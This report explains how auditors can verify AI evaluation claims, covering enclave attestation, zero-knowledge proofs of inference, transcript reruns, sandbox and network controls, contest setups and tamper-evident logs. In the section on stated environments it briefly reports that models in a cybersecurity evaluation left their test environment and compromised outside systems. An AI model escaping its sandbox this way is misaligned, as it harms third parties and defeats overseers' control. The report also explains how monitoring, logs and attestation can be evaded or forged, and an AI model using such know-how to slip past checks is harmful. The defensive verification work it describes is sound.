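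The auditor then needs evidence that the machine is at the neutral host. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach call this "proof of cloud". In Intel's version, the host records an identity number for each machine it installs and signs a statement that it owns the machine. The hardware includes the same number in its attestation reports, so the auditor can match the two. Google has a public registry that serves a similar purpose for its own machines, according to Flashbots, a blockchain research company that uses it.

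Both methods depend on accurate inventories. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach warn that a host could move a machine to an uncontrolled place, where it would still pass until the statement expired or the host updated its records. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft by Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), provides no built-in way to revoke a statement. The engineers' software makes statements valid for five years by default, although they recommend shorter periods. An evaluation that takes a few days needs a statement that lasts only about a week.

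A developer can also give up some control without moving its machines. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) describes a server that releases decryption keys only to machines with an acceptable report. The company is exploring whether other parties could review the code and run such servers independently. The server is meant to protect model weights and customers' data, but an evaluator could protect test questions in the same way. However, the server would also release keys to a machine with a forged report. Anthropic also notes that not all AI chips fully support enclaves yet.

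### Sealed machines

If the weights have to stay in the developer's building, the auditor can try to limit physical access to the machine. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose tamper-evident enclosures for AI chips. They consider this sufficient for verification because someone cheating could not tamper with a large number of chips unnoticed.

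That reasoning works less well for a single evaluation. Suppose inspectors open a random 5% of 10,000 enclosures. If the developer has tampered with 100 of them, the inspectors have a 99% chance of finding at least one, but if it has tampered with only one, their chance is 5%. The auditor should therefore inspect the machines that run the test, and should choose them at random from new stock, since a seal doesn't help if the developer has already extracted the key.

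Baker and colleagues describe a monitored room for the equipment that analyses a developer's data. People trusted by the developer control an outer room, block radio signals and make sure nobody leaves with data. The developer can then let inspectors bring in their own computers with less fear that its secrets will leak. An evaluation on a few machines would need only one such room.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a 1–2% increase in the cost of a whole data centre in typical cases, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with leaders' support. These figures describe what developers might tolerate, not what the equipment would cost. They estimate that new chips with built-in protection would take roughly four to eight years to displace the others in frontier development, so they also consider adding enclosures to existing chips.

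### Two vendors, public records and revoked keys

Running the same test on both Intel and AMD hardware guards against a dishonest chip maker or a leaked key at one company, but it requires a second run and adds to the risk of leaks. It offers much less protection against physical tampering, because the developer has access to both machines and the October 2025 research defeated both companies' enclaves. Both machines might also contain NVIDIA GPUs, in which case a dishonest NVIDIA or a leaked NVIDIA key could compromise both runs.

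Reproducible builds reduce the need to trust whoever supplies the software. They don't slow down the test, but they take engineering work, and someone has to rebuild the software. Trail of Bits reports that Meta had made progress but still found full reproducibility difficult.

Meta also publishes the identities of its authorised machines in external logs. An evaluator could likewise publish a list of approved chips before a test, which would prevent the developer from secretly using an unlisted one. However, outsiders would learn something about the developer's infrastructure, and the list would not prevent the misuse of a key from an approved chip.

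Chip makers can revoke a key once they know an attacker has extracted it. In November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists because the researchers behind the October attack had built a bot that produced fake reports with a genuine key. Auditors who downloaded the new list would reject the fakes, but the checking tool supplied with the bot used an old copy and kept accepting them. Updates that fix flaws have a similar weakness. Intel's *Trusted Computing Base Recovery Attestation* explains that operators must install them before a report can show that a machine is up to date.

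Revocation also raises doubts about earlier results. If Intel revokes a key in November, an auditor may not know whether somebody had already extracted the key when it signed a report in June. Intel can revoke only the keys it knows have been extracted. These researchers announced what they had done, but a developer that extracted a key to fake its results would have a strong reason to hide it.

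## Proving or repeating the computation

An auditor who doesn't trust the developer's chips can still check an answer in two ways. The developer can supply a mathematical proof that a committed model produced the answer, or someone the auditor trusts can rerun the model on other machines.

### Commit, prove and verify

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that a model with secret weights *W* turned the prompt *x* into the answer *y*, or F(*W*, *x*) = *y*, where F is the exact procedure the model follows.

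1. Commit. The developer picks a long random number *r* and publishes *C* = Commit(*W*, *r*), once per model.
2. Prove. After the model has answered, the developer calculates a proof, π = Prove(*W*, *r*, *x*, *y*).
3. Verify. Anyone can run Verify(*C*, *x*, *y*, π), which accepts or rejects. This takes neither the weights nor a GPU.

If the check passes, the developer almost certainly holds weights that match *C* and give *y* for *x*. This holds regardless of who owns the machine or what its chips have signed.

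A short check can cover trillions of multiplications because most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers), and a classic method checks a matrix product with far less computation than repeating it. Suppose the developer claims that *A* times *B* is *D*. The auditor picks a random column of numbers *v* and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Dv*. For *n*-by-*n* matrices, this takes about 3*n*² multiplications instead of *n*³. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime *p*, a wrong *D* passes with probability at most 1/*p*.

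Proof systems use more elaborate versions of this check that work on committed values the auditor never sees. They usually derive the random numbers from a hash of everything the developer has already committed to. This prevents the developer from fitting its errors to the numbers and removes the need for the two sides to exchange messages. A short proof of this kind is called a zkSNARK.

*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that proves which outputs a model produced over a whole dataset and packages the proofs into "verifiable evaluation attestations". These attestations rely on mathematics rather than a hardware signature. An auditor who has the correct answers can score the proved outputs without trusting the developer's scores.

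Speed was the obstacle to proving a model's computation. A 2024 system called zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) extrapolated from zkLLM's figures to 23 days of committing and 18 days of validation for a 2,000-token reply. Those estimates look far too pessimistic, because zkLLM commits to a model only once, and a single pass can cover a whole reply after it has been generated.

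### FlashProve

In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, an open-source prototype built with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters but uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) gives the main measurements. On one H100 with 24 processor cores, the prover handles about 110 tokens per second. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, and the commitment lasts for about 16 million requests. The proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB, and checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads or 21 seconds on one.

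The speed of 110 tokens per second includes prompt tokens. In the main benchmark, each proof covered only one generated token, but Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that checking every token of a reply did not measurably change the speed.

Across the runs, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used serving program, takes to process the same text as a prompt. At the heaviest load, it took 94 times as much. Models process prompts three to five times faster than they generate text, according to *DiFR*, so the overhead relative to generating the text would be nearer 15 to 30 times.

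The time and storage these proofs need are manageable for a multiple-choice test. MMLU has 14,042 questions, and each needs a one-token answer. If every question exactly filled the 1,024-token window, proving the whole test would take about 36 hours on one H100 and produce 264 GB of proofs. An auditor with 24 processor cores could check them in under four hours by running a separate proof on each core.

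Other tests can exceed the window. FrontierMath allows a model a million tokens per problem, nearly a thousand times the window's length. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) lists further limits from Anthropic's technical report. FlashProve works only on mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture, and the time a proof takes could leak information about the weights.

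FlashProve's most awkward limitation for evaluations is that it proves a different calculation from the one a commercial service performs. Proofs need exact equality, so the system replaces the model's floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of significant digits, with whole numbers. It also requires the model to pick its highest-scoring token every time, whereas most services pick at random according to the scores. None of 192 stored replies from ordinary floating-point serving matched the integer model's choices at every position.

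*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) reports that FlashProve's top choice of token differs from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If mismatches were independent, even the lower rate would let fewer than one in a thousand 100-token replies match throughout. A failed match is therefore no evidence that a company substituted another model.

FlashProve has a looser policy that accepts tokens the integer model scored slightly below its highest-scoring token. This policy can accept ordinary replies, but Ticong points out that it does not establish how the text was produced. The developer could instead run the whole evaluation on the integer model and prove every answer exactly. The published score would then be the integer model's and would only approximate the product's.

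The approximation may be quite good. Solberg built an integer version of the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Its top choice of token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions, but it scored 81.8% on MMLU, against 83.2% for the original, and 88.0% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, against 88.6%. FlashProve's team did not run any such benchmark.

An auditor must also trust the checking software. Anthropic proved the protocol's security properties in Lean and supplies a slow verifier, also written in Lean, that is proven to accept only statements the security theorem covers. The fast verifier, written in C++, has no such guarantee, but the two verifiers agreed on every test proof. The prover has no formal guarantee either. This is mainly a risk for the developer, because a fault in the prover could leak the weights but could not make a sound verifier accept a false statement.

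Finally, someone has to identify the model that *C* stands for. Ticong advises customers to get the commitment from a trusted party, not from the service they are checking. An auditor may only need to check that the evaluation and the product carry the same commitment, which shows that the same weights served both, whatever the developer calls them. The report of *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a meeting on AI verification, singled out this use as feasible with current methods and commercially attractive.

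### Sable and other rivals

Solberg's system, Sable, came out the same month with nearly the opposite tradeoffs. It handles much longer texts and random sampling, but its proofs are far larger and do not hide the weights.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick, about 17 billion parameters used per token | Qwen2.5-32B, all 32.5 billion used |
| GPU | One H100 | One RTX PRO 6000 |
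| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proving speed | 110 tokens per second | 41–65 tokens per second |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB | 141–362 MB |
| Checking time on one core | 21 seconds | 19–40 seconds |
| GPU time compared with serving | 72–94 times | 41–50 times its own integer engine, about 90 times a standard one |
| Random sampling of tokens | Not checked | Checked |
| Weights stay secret | Yes | No |

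The two systems take about the same time per active parameter and token, so the difference in raw speed mostly comes from the models. Proving a text of 4,096 tokens with Sable costs about 6.4 cents at public GPU prices. Solberg calculates that about 20,000 Sable proofs would leak a closed model's weights, and MMLU alone would need 14,042 if each question had its own proof. Sable therefore suits open models. Anyone can recompute its commitment from the public weights, so nobody has to vouch for *C*.

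According to Infobae, the start-up Attestable reports 53 to 77 tokens per second on another model but has not published its code. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, by noze, describes these as alpha results on a single H100, with a window of 16,000 tokens and whole-number matrix multiplication. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens, while FlashProve takes about nine seconds on the same model. Speeds are improving quickly enough that the window size and the whole-number arithmetic now seem to be the harder problems.

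### Proofs of randomly chosen parts

A faster kind of proof covers only part of the calculation. In the method from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the company commits to a record of every intermediate value and then reveals the entries along a few random paths. On Llama-2-7B and a small image model, this cut proving time from minutes to milliseconds.

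Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, uses the same principle to avoid integer models. The service runs in ordinary floating-point arithmetic and commits to its intermediate results. A later proof shows that randomly chosen blocks are correct to within rounding error. If a share σ of the computation is bad, *k* random blocks expose it with probability

1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ.

With σ at one half and ten blocks, a cheat would escape detection once in 1,024 attempts. That is too often, because the company can produce proofs in private, throw away the failures and try again. Song's default is therefore 105 blocks in each of three groups, which allows for 2⁶⁴ such attempts. When an outsider supplies the random numbers after the company has committed, 51 blocks per group are enough for a somewhat weaker guarantee.

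At the default threshold, a company could still skip almost half the computation or replace almost half the tokens in every reply. Song accepts this because a company has to cheat on a large scale to save money. Someone who wants a better test score can cheat on a small scale, because changing the single token that holds the final answer can make a wrong response right. Song lists small tampering with output among the things the design does not prevent. The prototype is also slow, and one proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time.

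### Why two honest runs differ

Repeating the computation avoids most of the mathematics needed to prove it. The developer commits to every transcript of the evaluation, each with the prompt, the full answer, the settings and the seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). A trusted party then reruns some of them. But if it generates the answers again and compares them word for word, it will accuse honest developers.

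The results differ because of rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, then does the same with the second 4, so the total is 1,000. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 1,008 and rounds that to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits but add thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the chip is handling. In a mixture-of-experts model, other people's requests can also affect which part of the model handles a given token.

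These tiny differences matter when two candidate tokens are almost tied, because one run can then pick a different token, and everything after it can change. In a 2025 experiment by Horace He that *DiFR* cites, one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next token, and gave 80 different answers. He also showed that special software can make the results identical on fixed hardware. If the developer and the rerunning party both used that software on the same type of chip, they could compare answers exactly. Otherwise, they would need to allow for some differences.

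### TOPLOC and DiFR

Both methods give the model the finished transcript to read instead of having it generate a new one, so one changed token doesn't change the tokens after it. The party rerunning the computation can see what the model would have calculated at each position. Reading is also faster than generating. Ong and colleagues report a speedup of up to 100 times, but the three to five times reported in *DiFR* is a safer figure for planning.

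TOPLOC, a method by Ong and colleagues, records the largest activations in the model's last layer. Rounding disturbs small values much more than large ones, so the largest stay nearly the same from chip to chip. The method packs them into 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, about a thousandth of the space the full activations would need. Whoever reruns the computation recalculates the values and rejects the transcript if too many have the wrong magnitude or if their remaining digits are too far off.

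In tests on three models and thousands of replies, TOPLOC detected every change of model, prompt or numerical precision and raised no false alarms, even across different types of GPU. Even zero errors in 3,000 trials would be compatible with a true error rate of 0.1%. *DiFR* reports that TOPLOC's single fixed threshold fails on smaller changes such as quantisation. The values TOPLOC records seem adequate for detecting such changes, because a classifier trained on them detected 4-bit quantisation within a few tokens.

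A more basic weakness is that activations show only that the model has processed the text. A developer could take answers from a stronger model or a human expert, run them through the released model and record genuine activations. *DiFR* says such a record proves "reconstructability", not who generated the text. This trick is of little use to companies that want to save money, because they would still have to run the real model, but a developer that wants a higher score would have reason to pay for the extra run.

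Token-DiFR, the main method in *DiFR*, addresses this by checking the choice of each token. Many serving programs give each candidate token *i* the value

*z*ᵢ = *ℓ*ᵢ + *T* × *g*ᵢ,

where *ℓ*ᵢ is the model's score, *g*ᵢ a random number that follows from the seed, and *T* the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance matters. The program picks the token with the highest value. Someone with the same model and seed can recalculate the values and measure how far the token in the transcript falls short of the best one. In honest runs over 98% of tokens match exactly, and where they differ there are usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Text from another source would soon stand out. The auditor should choose the seed, because a developer that chose it could try many and keep the one that led to the right answer.

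Subtler changes are harder to detect. The tests measured accuracy with false alarms held to 1%, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Token-DiFR scored above 0.999 for 4-bit quantisation within 300 tokens. It usually needed 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect rounding in the cache, which holds the intermediate results a model stores as it generates text. A companion method that compares compressed activations detected 4-bit quantisation from two tokens, but it has the same weakness as TOPLOC.

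Mixed hardware makes small changes harder to detect. With Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, honest results varied enough across two types of GPU to hide a rise in sampling temperature from 1.0 to 1.1. When the GPU and software matched, the change could be detected within a few thousand tokens. One honest set-up, which used a different serving program, differed from the reference about as much as a model with a rounded cache did, and the researchers left it out of their main honest sample. That was reasonable, but an auditor who does the same accepts that some honest developers will fail.

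### How many transcripts to rerun

Suppose an evaluation has 10,000 transcripts, of which 100, or 1%, are false. The trusted party reruns 300 chosen at random. Each draw has about a 99% chance of hitting a genuine transcript, so the probability of finding at least one false one is about

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If every question counts equally, 100 false transcripts can raise the score by at most one percentage point. A developer that wanted five points would have to falsify at least 500 transcripts, and would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of escaping detection. Rerunning a 3% sample therefore reliably detects large exaggerations but often misses small frauds. With ten false transcripts, the chance of detection falls to 26%, and raising it to 95% would take about 2,600 reruns.

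When a test is small, the trusted party should rerun every problem instead of a sample. FrontierMath's hardest tier had only 48 private problems, and rerunning half of them would have only a 50% chance of catching a single false transcript.

The calculation also assumes that a rerun always detects a false transcript. If it does so only half the time, the 95% chance of detection falls to 78%. If reruns also wrongly flag 1% of honest transcripts, 300 reruns would produce about three false alarms, which is also the average number of false transcripts in the sample. The auditor should therefore run each flagged transcript a second time on the developer's own type of chip. Even a confirmed mismatch may be an accident. *DiFR* mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks and kept the most likely tokens from appearing.

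The order of events matters as much as the sample size. The developer has to commit to all 10,000 transcripts before anyone draws the 300, and it must not be able to predict or repeat the draw. If a fraud had a 5% chance of escaping detection in one draw, a developer that could repeat the draw would need only about 20 attempts, on average, to get a sample that missed it.

### Cost, secrecy and trust

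| | Zero-knowledge proof | Rerunning a random sample |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's extra work | About 72–94 times the GPU time of reading the text, with FlashProve | Saving and committing to the transcripts |
| Auditor's work | Seconds per proof on an ordinary processor | One reading of each sampled transcript, on machines that can hold the model |
| Who sees the weights | Only the developer, if the proof hides them | The developer and whoever does the rerun |
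| Whom or what one must trust | The verifier's design and code | Whoever does the rerun, their chips and the random draw |
| Strength of the evidence | Near certainty for each proved answer | A probability for the whole set |
| Model covered | An integer version | The model as the developer ran it |

Rerunning the computation takes much less computing than proving it. Rerunning a 3% sample needs less than 3% of the original computing time, because a model processes existing text faster than it generates new text. But someone other than the developer has to hold the weights, any hidden instructions and the seeds. This is easy for an open model. For a closed model, the rerun could take place in a guarded room at the developer's site or in an enclave at a neutral host, but the enclave would again require trusting a chip maker.

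Zero-knowledge proofs let the developer keep the weights private, and anyone can check the proofs years later. Neither proving nor repeating the computation hides the questions from the developer, so an evaluator with a secret test set would still need an enclave or the developer's promise not to misuse the questions.

The developer and auditor could also combine the two methods. The developer would run the evaluation on the integer model and commit to all 10,000 transcripts, and the auditor would ask for proofs of 300 random ones. At FlashProve's overhead, and with transcripts of similar length that fit the window, proving those 300 would take two to three times the GPU time needed to read all 10,000. Nobody outside the company would see the weights, and if 1% of the transcripts were fraudulent, the auditor would still have about a 95% chance of catching at least one. But the auditor would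 have no evidence that the developer had produced only those 10,000 transcripts.

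## Controls on tools, network access and outside help

A rerun or a proof can show that a model produced a certain text from a certain prompt, but the check would still pass if the prompt contained a solution the model had just downloaded or a hint from an engineer. This matters most for agents. The model writes a command, the harness runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. A long task can take hundreds of these steps, and outside help can enter at any of them.

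### What a stated environment consists of

Most of the controls below rely on a container, which runs software in isolation, with its own files and processes. An evaluator starts it from an image, a saved copy of everything the container should initially hold.

| Condition | How an evaluator enforces it | Record of the setting | Record of what happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tools | The harness runs only tools on an approved list | Hash of the harness and the list | Log of every call, including refused ones |
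| Internet access | The container has no network, or a single gateway that passes only approved addresses | Hash of the network settings | The gateway's log of connections |
| Files present | Each run starts from a fresh image, with read-only test files and the answers on another machine | Hash of the image | Log of opened files, and a second hash of the test files after the run |
| Time limit | A timer outside the container stops the run | The stated limit | Start and stop times from a clock the developer doesn't control |
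| Retries | An outside counter gives each run a number | The stated number of attempts | List of all numbered runs, including failures |
| Human intervention | Nobody can log in, and the instructions are final before the start | Hash of the instructions and access rules | Log of every login and every input to the model |

The third column shows that somebody configured a control, and the fourth gives evidence that the control held. A hash of a firewall's settings, like the measurement of a program as it loads, does not reveal later changes. The hash also does not show that all traffic had to pass through that firewall. The evaluator can try a forbidden connection from inside the container before, during and after the run, but a refusal shows only that the control worked on that route at that moment. Even a sincere statement that a test was isolated can be false. According to the security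 vendor OPAQUE (2026), OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that models in a cybersecurity evaluation had left their test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

MITRE's draft framework for continuous attestation similarly separates evidence about the platform, the software image and what the software does while it runs. An ordinary enclave report covers the platform and the image, but most of the fourth column concerns what the software does while it runs.

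Who writes the record also matters. NVIDIA's *Trusted Computing Base*, a guide to the company's NemoClaw software for running agents in a sandbox, classes the agent, any settings it can change and any status files it writes as untrusted. An evaluator should likewise ignore a file in which the agent reports that it stayed offline. NVIDIA trusts the operator, and its guide excludes attacks by anyone with full control of the host machine, because that person already controls the sandbox. This makes sense for a company guarding its own computers against an agent, but when a developer tests its own model, the developer is the operator, and the same assumption would mean trusting the party whose claims are being checked.

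### Contests that the organiser runs

The simplest solution is for someone else to run the test. The AI Mathematical Olympiad, a series of contests for open models, does this on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions. Entrants submit code and a model, which Kaggle runs on its own machines. In the third contest, AIMO 3, each entry had one H100 and five hours for 50 olympiad-level problems, according to *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026). Entries could run Python code but could not call a model elsewhere. Nitarach's entry set aside 15 minutes for start-up and delays, which left 342 seconds per problem. The top leaderboard score was 46 in April 2026, compared with winning scores of 29 in 2024 and 34 in 2025.

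ARC Prize uses Kaggle in the same way for its 2026 contests. Entries have no internet access during evaluation, and entrants must publish their code before they receive official scores on the private test. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* offers $150,000 for the first eligible entry to reach 85% on the private puzzles. A team from NVIDIA won on the 2025 public leaderboard with 24.03%. A newer contest uses environments like video games and keeps some hidden so that entrants can't prepare for them. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026) reports that the leading entry in June was a small open model that plays by writing and running Python.

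These Kaggle contests need little attestation because the organiser already knows what a hardware signature would confirm. Kaggle chooses the machine, cuts the network connection, supplies the questions and enforces the time limit, so an entrant can't swap the model or send it a hint during the run. Outsiders still have to trust the organiser, but the organiser usually has no stake in a particular entrant's score, and published code lets others repeat the run.

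A contest score can mislead if entrants are allowed many submissions. Nitarach submitted the same system 21 times and got scores from 34 to 42, with an average of 39.3. Nitarach estimated that each run had a 5.6% chance of scoring at least 42. At that rate, using all 42 permitted submissions on the unchanged system would give about a 91% chance of reaching that score at least once. A final score on separate private problems corrects for much of this, provided that entrants cannot choose among many private results.

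Organiser control also excludes models whose developers won't hand over the weights. Nitarach notes that in a March 2025 evaluation, commercial models with enough compute solved all 50 problems of the second AIMO contest, on which the best open entry scored 34. The most tightly controlled contests therefore leave out many of the models whose claims people most want to check.

### Closed models in an organiser's container

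First Proof, a project that tests AI systems on unpublished research problems in mathematics, has found a compromise. In its trial round in February 2026, anyone could try any system, and an article in Nature says there was no way to check independently whether people had helped. For the next round, the organisers ran everything themselves. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, describe the procedure for each entry:

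1. The organisers rented a new machine in their own cloud account and copied the team's code and the ten problems onto it.
2. They built a container and started the code. It could use the internet to call AI models and, to a limited extent, to fetch material such as papers. Only the organisers' address could connect to the machine from outside.
3. The system had to solve the problems without further interaction, and a timer stopped it after 24 hours.
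4. The organisers collected the answers and logs and shut down the machine.

They tested ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three systems from academic teams, all of which relied on publicly available models. At least two expert referees marked each answer without knowing which system had written it. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. (First Proof has received unrestricted donations from Anthropic and OpenAI.)

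Abouzaid and colleagues rate the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the trial round and "near-guaranteed" in the second. The qualifier "near" is warranted because the models ran on their developers' servers. The organisers could log each model's inputs and outputs but could not see how the outputs were produced. A company could have put a stronger model, or even a person, behind the interface. Nobody has suggested that this happened. The requirement to use public models also makes some substitutions easier to detect, because an auditor can compare the answers with those other customers get.

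The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence (IOAI) gives organisers less control. According to its *AI Models Track Rules Format* (2026), each entrant organisation runs its own model and submits the solution to Kaggle, which scores every entry in the same environment. The organisers release the tasks at the start of the matching student round, with three problems for each six-hour window, and allow 50 submissions per problem. Kaggle can enforce the submission limit, but entrants declare whether their models used the internet, search tools, code execution or outside libraries, so verification of those conditions depends on their honesty.

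### The Olympiad results of 2025 and 2026

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a contest for school students, who sit two supervised exams of four and a half hours each. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores, but only Google had officially entered, according to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025).

OpenAI tested its model on the published problems. In an announcement that Willison reproduces, the company said it had kept to the students' time limits and given the model no tools or internet access. Three former medallists marked each proof and had to agree on the score, which came to 35 out of 42. Google's answers went to the IMO's own coordinators, who settle students' marks. Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, called the results "officially graded and certified" in a statement that Willison also quotes.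 Google had given its model a collection of worked solutions and some general hints, according to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*. Students no doubt study worked solutions too, but they can't bring them into the exam.

Google therefore had better evidence for its marks, but not for the conditions of its run. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed* reports that the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation "cannot validate the methods", including the amount of compute and whether people had helped. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* mentions concerns about scientific validity and transparency, because nobody had explained what official certification would involve. Readers had to take each company's word about tools, network access and human help, and a certificate could easily suggest that somebody had checked.

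A system that writes a hundred proofs and submits the best has an advantage over a student, and if its engineers pick the best proof, it has also had human help. A few weeks before the contest, Myers (2025) proposed a protocol in a discussion among Lean users. An AI that made several attempts would have to choose among them itself, and it could submit only about as much work as a student. The coordinators who had marked the students' work on a problem would also mark the AI's.

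NVIDIA's entry in 2026 came close to that protocol. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that began with 384 attempts at each problem and revised the most promising ones. Three versions of the model then marked the finalists 48 times each, and the system submitted the proof with the highest average. Official graders gave it 30 points, one more than a gold medal required. The system's own judges and a separate panel of AI models had both put the total at about 32. Both gave more credit than the graders on two problems, where the proofs earned only one point each, so marking by a separate panel of models was no substitute for human marking.

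The time limit affected the score. The team let the system keep running after the contest, and after nearly eight and a half hours of searching, it found a better answer to Problem 6. Independent mathematicians, working without the official marking scheme, gave this answer four points instead of one. A developer that exceeded the time limit without disclosing it could have claimed 33 points.

Moshkov and colleagues say that the system used no external tools or internet access. This is again the developer's account, but outsiders can investigate it further than the 2025 claims because NVIDIA released the models, the code and the submitted proofs. Someone with enough GPUs could run the system offline on new problems. A similar score would make the original claim much more believable by showing that the system can perform this well offline, but it would not show what happened during the contest.

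### Reading the transcripts

An agent's transcript contains what the model read and wrote at each step, as far as the harness recorded it. A reviewer can check it for commands that open files outside the task folder, searches for the exact wording of a question, or an answer that appears without any work leading to it. Leftover files are a risk in programming tests. If an evaluator copies a project to test whether a model can fix an old bug, the copy's version history may still contain the fix.

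First Proof shows why answers alone may not show whether a model looked something up during a test. Three of the four systems solved Problem 2, all by adapting a proof that the problem's author had published for a similar case. Several solutions followed that paper's wording, in places line by line, and reused its labels without citing it. The models might have fetched the paper during the run or learned it in training, and the answer could look the same either way. First Proof allowed limited fetching, so retrieving the paper may not have broken its rules, although Abouzaid and colleagues say they would have flagged a human's submission for plagiarism. In a test that forbids internet access, a developer accused of breaking that rule would need the logs to defend itself.

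People can't read every transcript from a large run. NVIDIA's system produced about 2.31 billion tokens for the six olympiad problems, or roughly 1.7 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 60 years to read them. Reviewers therefore have to sample the transcripts or search them with software.

*A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) tested one form of automatic search on records of agents exchanging messages. The researchers staged 240 runs, half of which contained one of six known problems. One of these problems was an agent fetching a forbidden web address, which happened in 20 runs, and in another 20 an agent fetched an allowed one. The program flagged all 120 problem runs and raised no false alarms. These were easy cases, because the researchers had written a rule for each problem in advance and the records contained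 all the information needed to apply it. In a real evaluation, a leaked answer could be on a site that nobody had thought to forbid or in a file with a harmless name.

A suspicious entry in a transcript can show that a control failed, but a clean transcript is weaker evidence that the control held, because the harness may not have recorded everything or somebody may have edited the transcript before handing it over.

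### Tamper-evident logs

In a draft proposal for records of AI agents' actions, Emirdag points out that an operator can alter the logs it keeps and that nobody else vouches for them. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable. In a simple version, each entry gets a hash that also covers the previous hash, like the running value that many systems keep as they measure software. If a developer deletes a web search at step 40 of a 1,000-step run, the hash at step 40 and all later hashes change. The developer could recalculate them all, so an auditor can detect the change only if a hash has already left the developer's control. If the harness sends the latest hash to the auditor every minute, the developer has at most a minute to rewrite an entry before the auditor holds a hash that would reveal the change.

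Alshammari and colleagues arrange the hashes in a tree instead. Their program hashes every record, then repeatedly combines the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. It then signs a receipt that contains the root and a hash of the whole file. On a laptop, checking a file with 1,000 hashed items took a median of 31 milliseconds.

A hash tree also lets a developer disclose part of a log. The developer can prove that one of 1,000 records is included under the signed root by revealing that record and about ten hashes. It could show an auditor the network requests while keeping the model's reasoning secret. The auditor would still need some assurance, such as a signed count of requests, that the developer had not withheld any.

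The log is protected only once the program signs it. Alshammari and colleagues say the protection does not cover events nobody recorded, a compromised recorder, or false records that are consistent with each other. Emirdag wants omissions to be detectable, which is harder than detecting edits. Numbered entries reveal a deleted line but not a request that was never logged. A second recorder can help. If the harness recorded 212 web requests and the network gateway recorded 215, the auditor knows three are missing from the harness's log. This works best if the two recorders share no software and the developer controls only one of them.

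### TRACE and hardware-signed records

In June 2026 OPAQUE introduced TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), a format that ties such records to hardware attestation. AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute helped develop it, and in August the non-profit Linux Foundation (2026) announced that it would take over governance of the format. According to Infosecurity Magazine (2026), TRACE combines existing specifications, including the attester, verifier and relying-party roles from RFC 9334 and a draft standard for public logs.

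The table lists the main parts of the sample record that the TRACE project published with version 0.1.

| Part of the record | Contents | What it could show in an evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Developer, name, version and hash of the weights | Which model the operator set up |
| Runtime | Type of enclave and measurement of its software | Which software loaded, and on what kind of chip |
| Policy | Hash of the rules, with the mode set to "enforce" | Which controls the operator configured |
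| Tool transcript | Hash of the log and the number of calls, here three | Which tool calls the software recorded |
| Appraisal | A verifier's verdict and the policy it applied | Who checked the evidence |
| Transparency | Address of an entry in a public log | That someone registered the record |

The hardware link is meant to work as follows. Software inside an enclave compares each tool call with the policy, allows or refuses it, and logs the result. The hardware reports the software's measurement, and a signature ties the report to the policy and the log.

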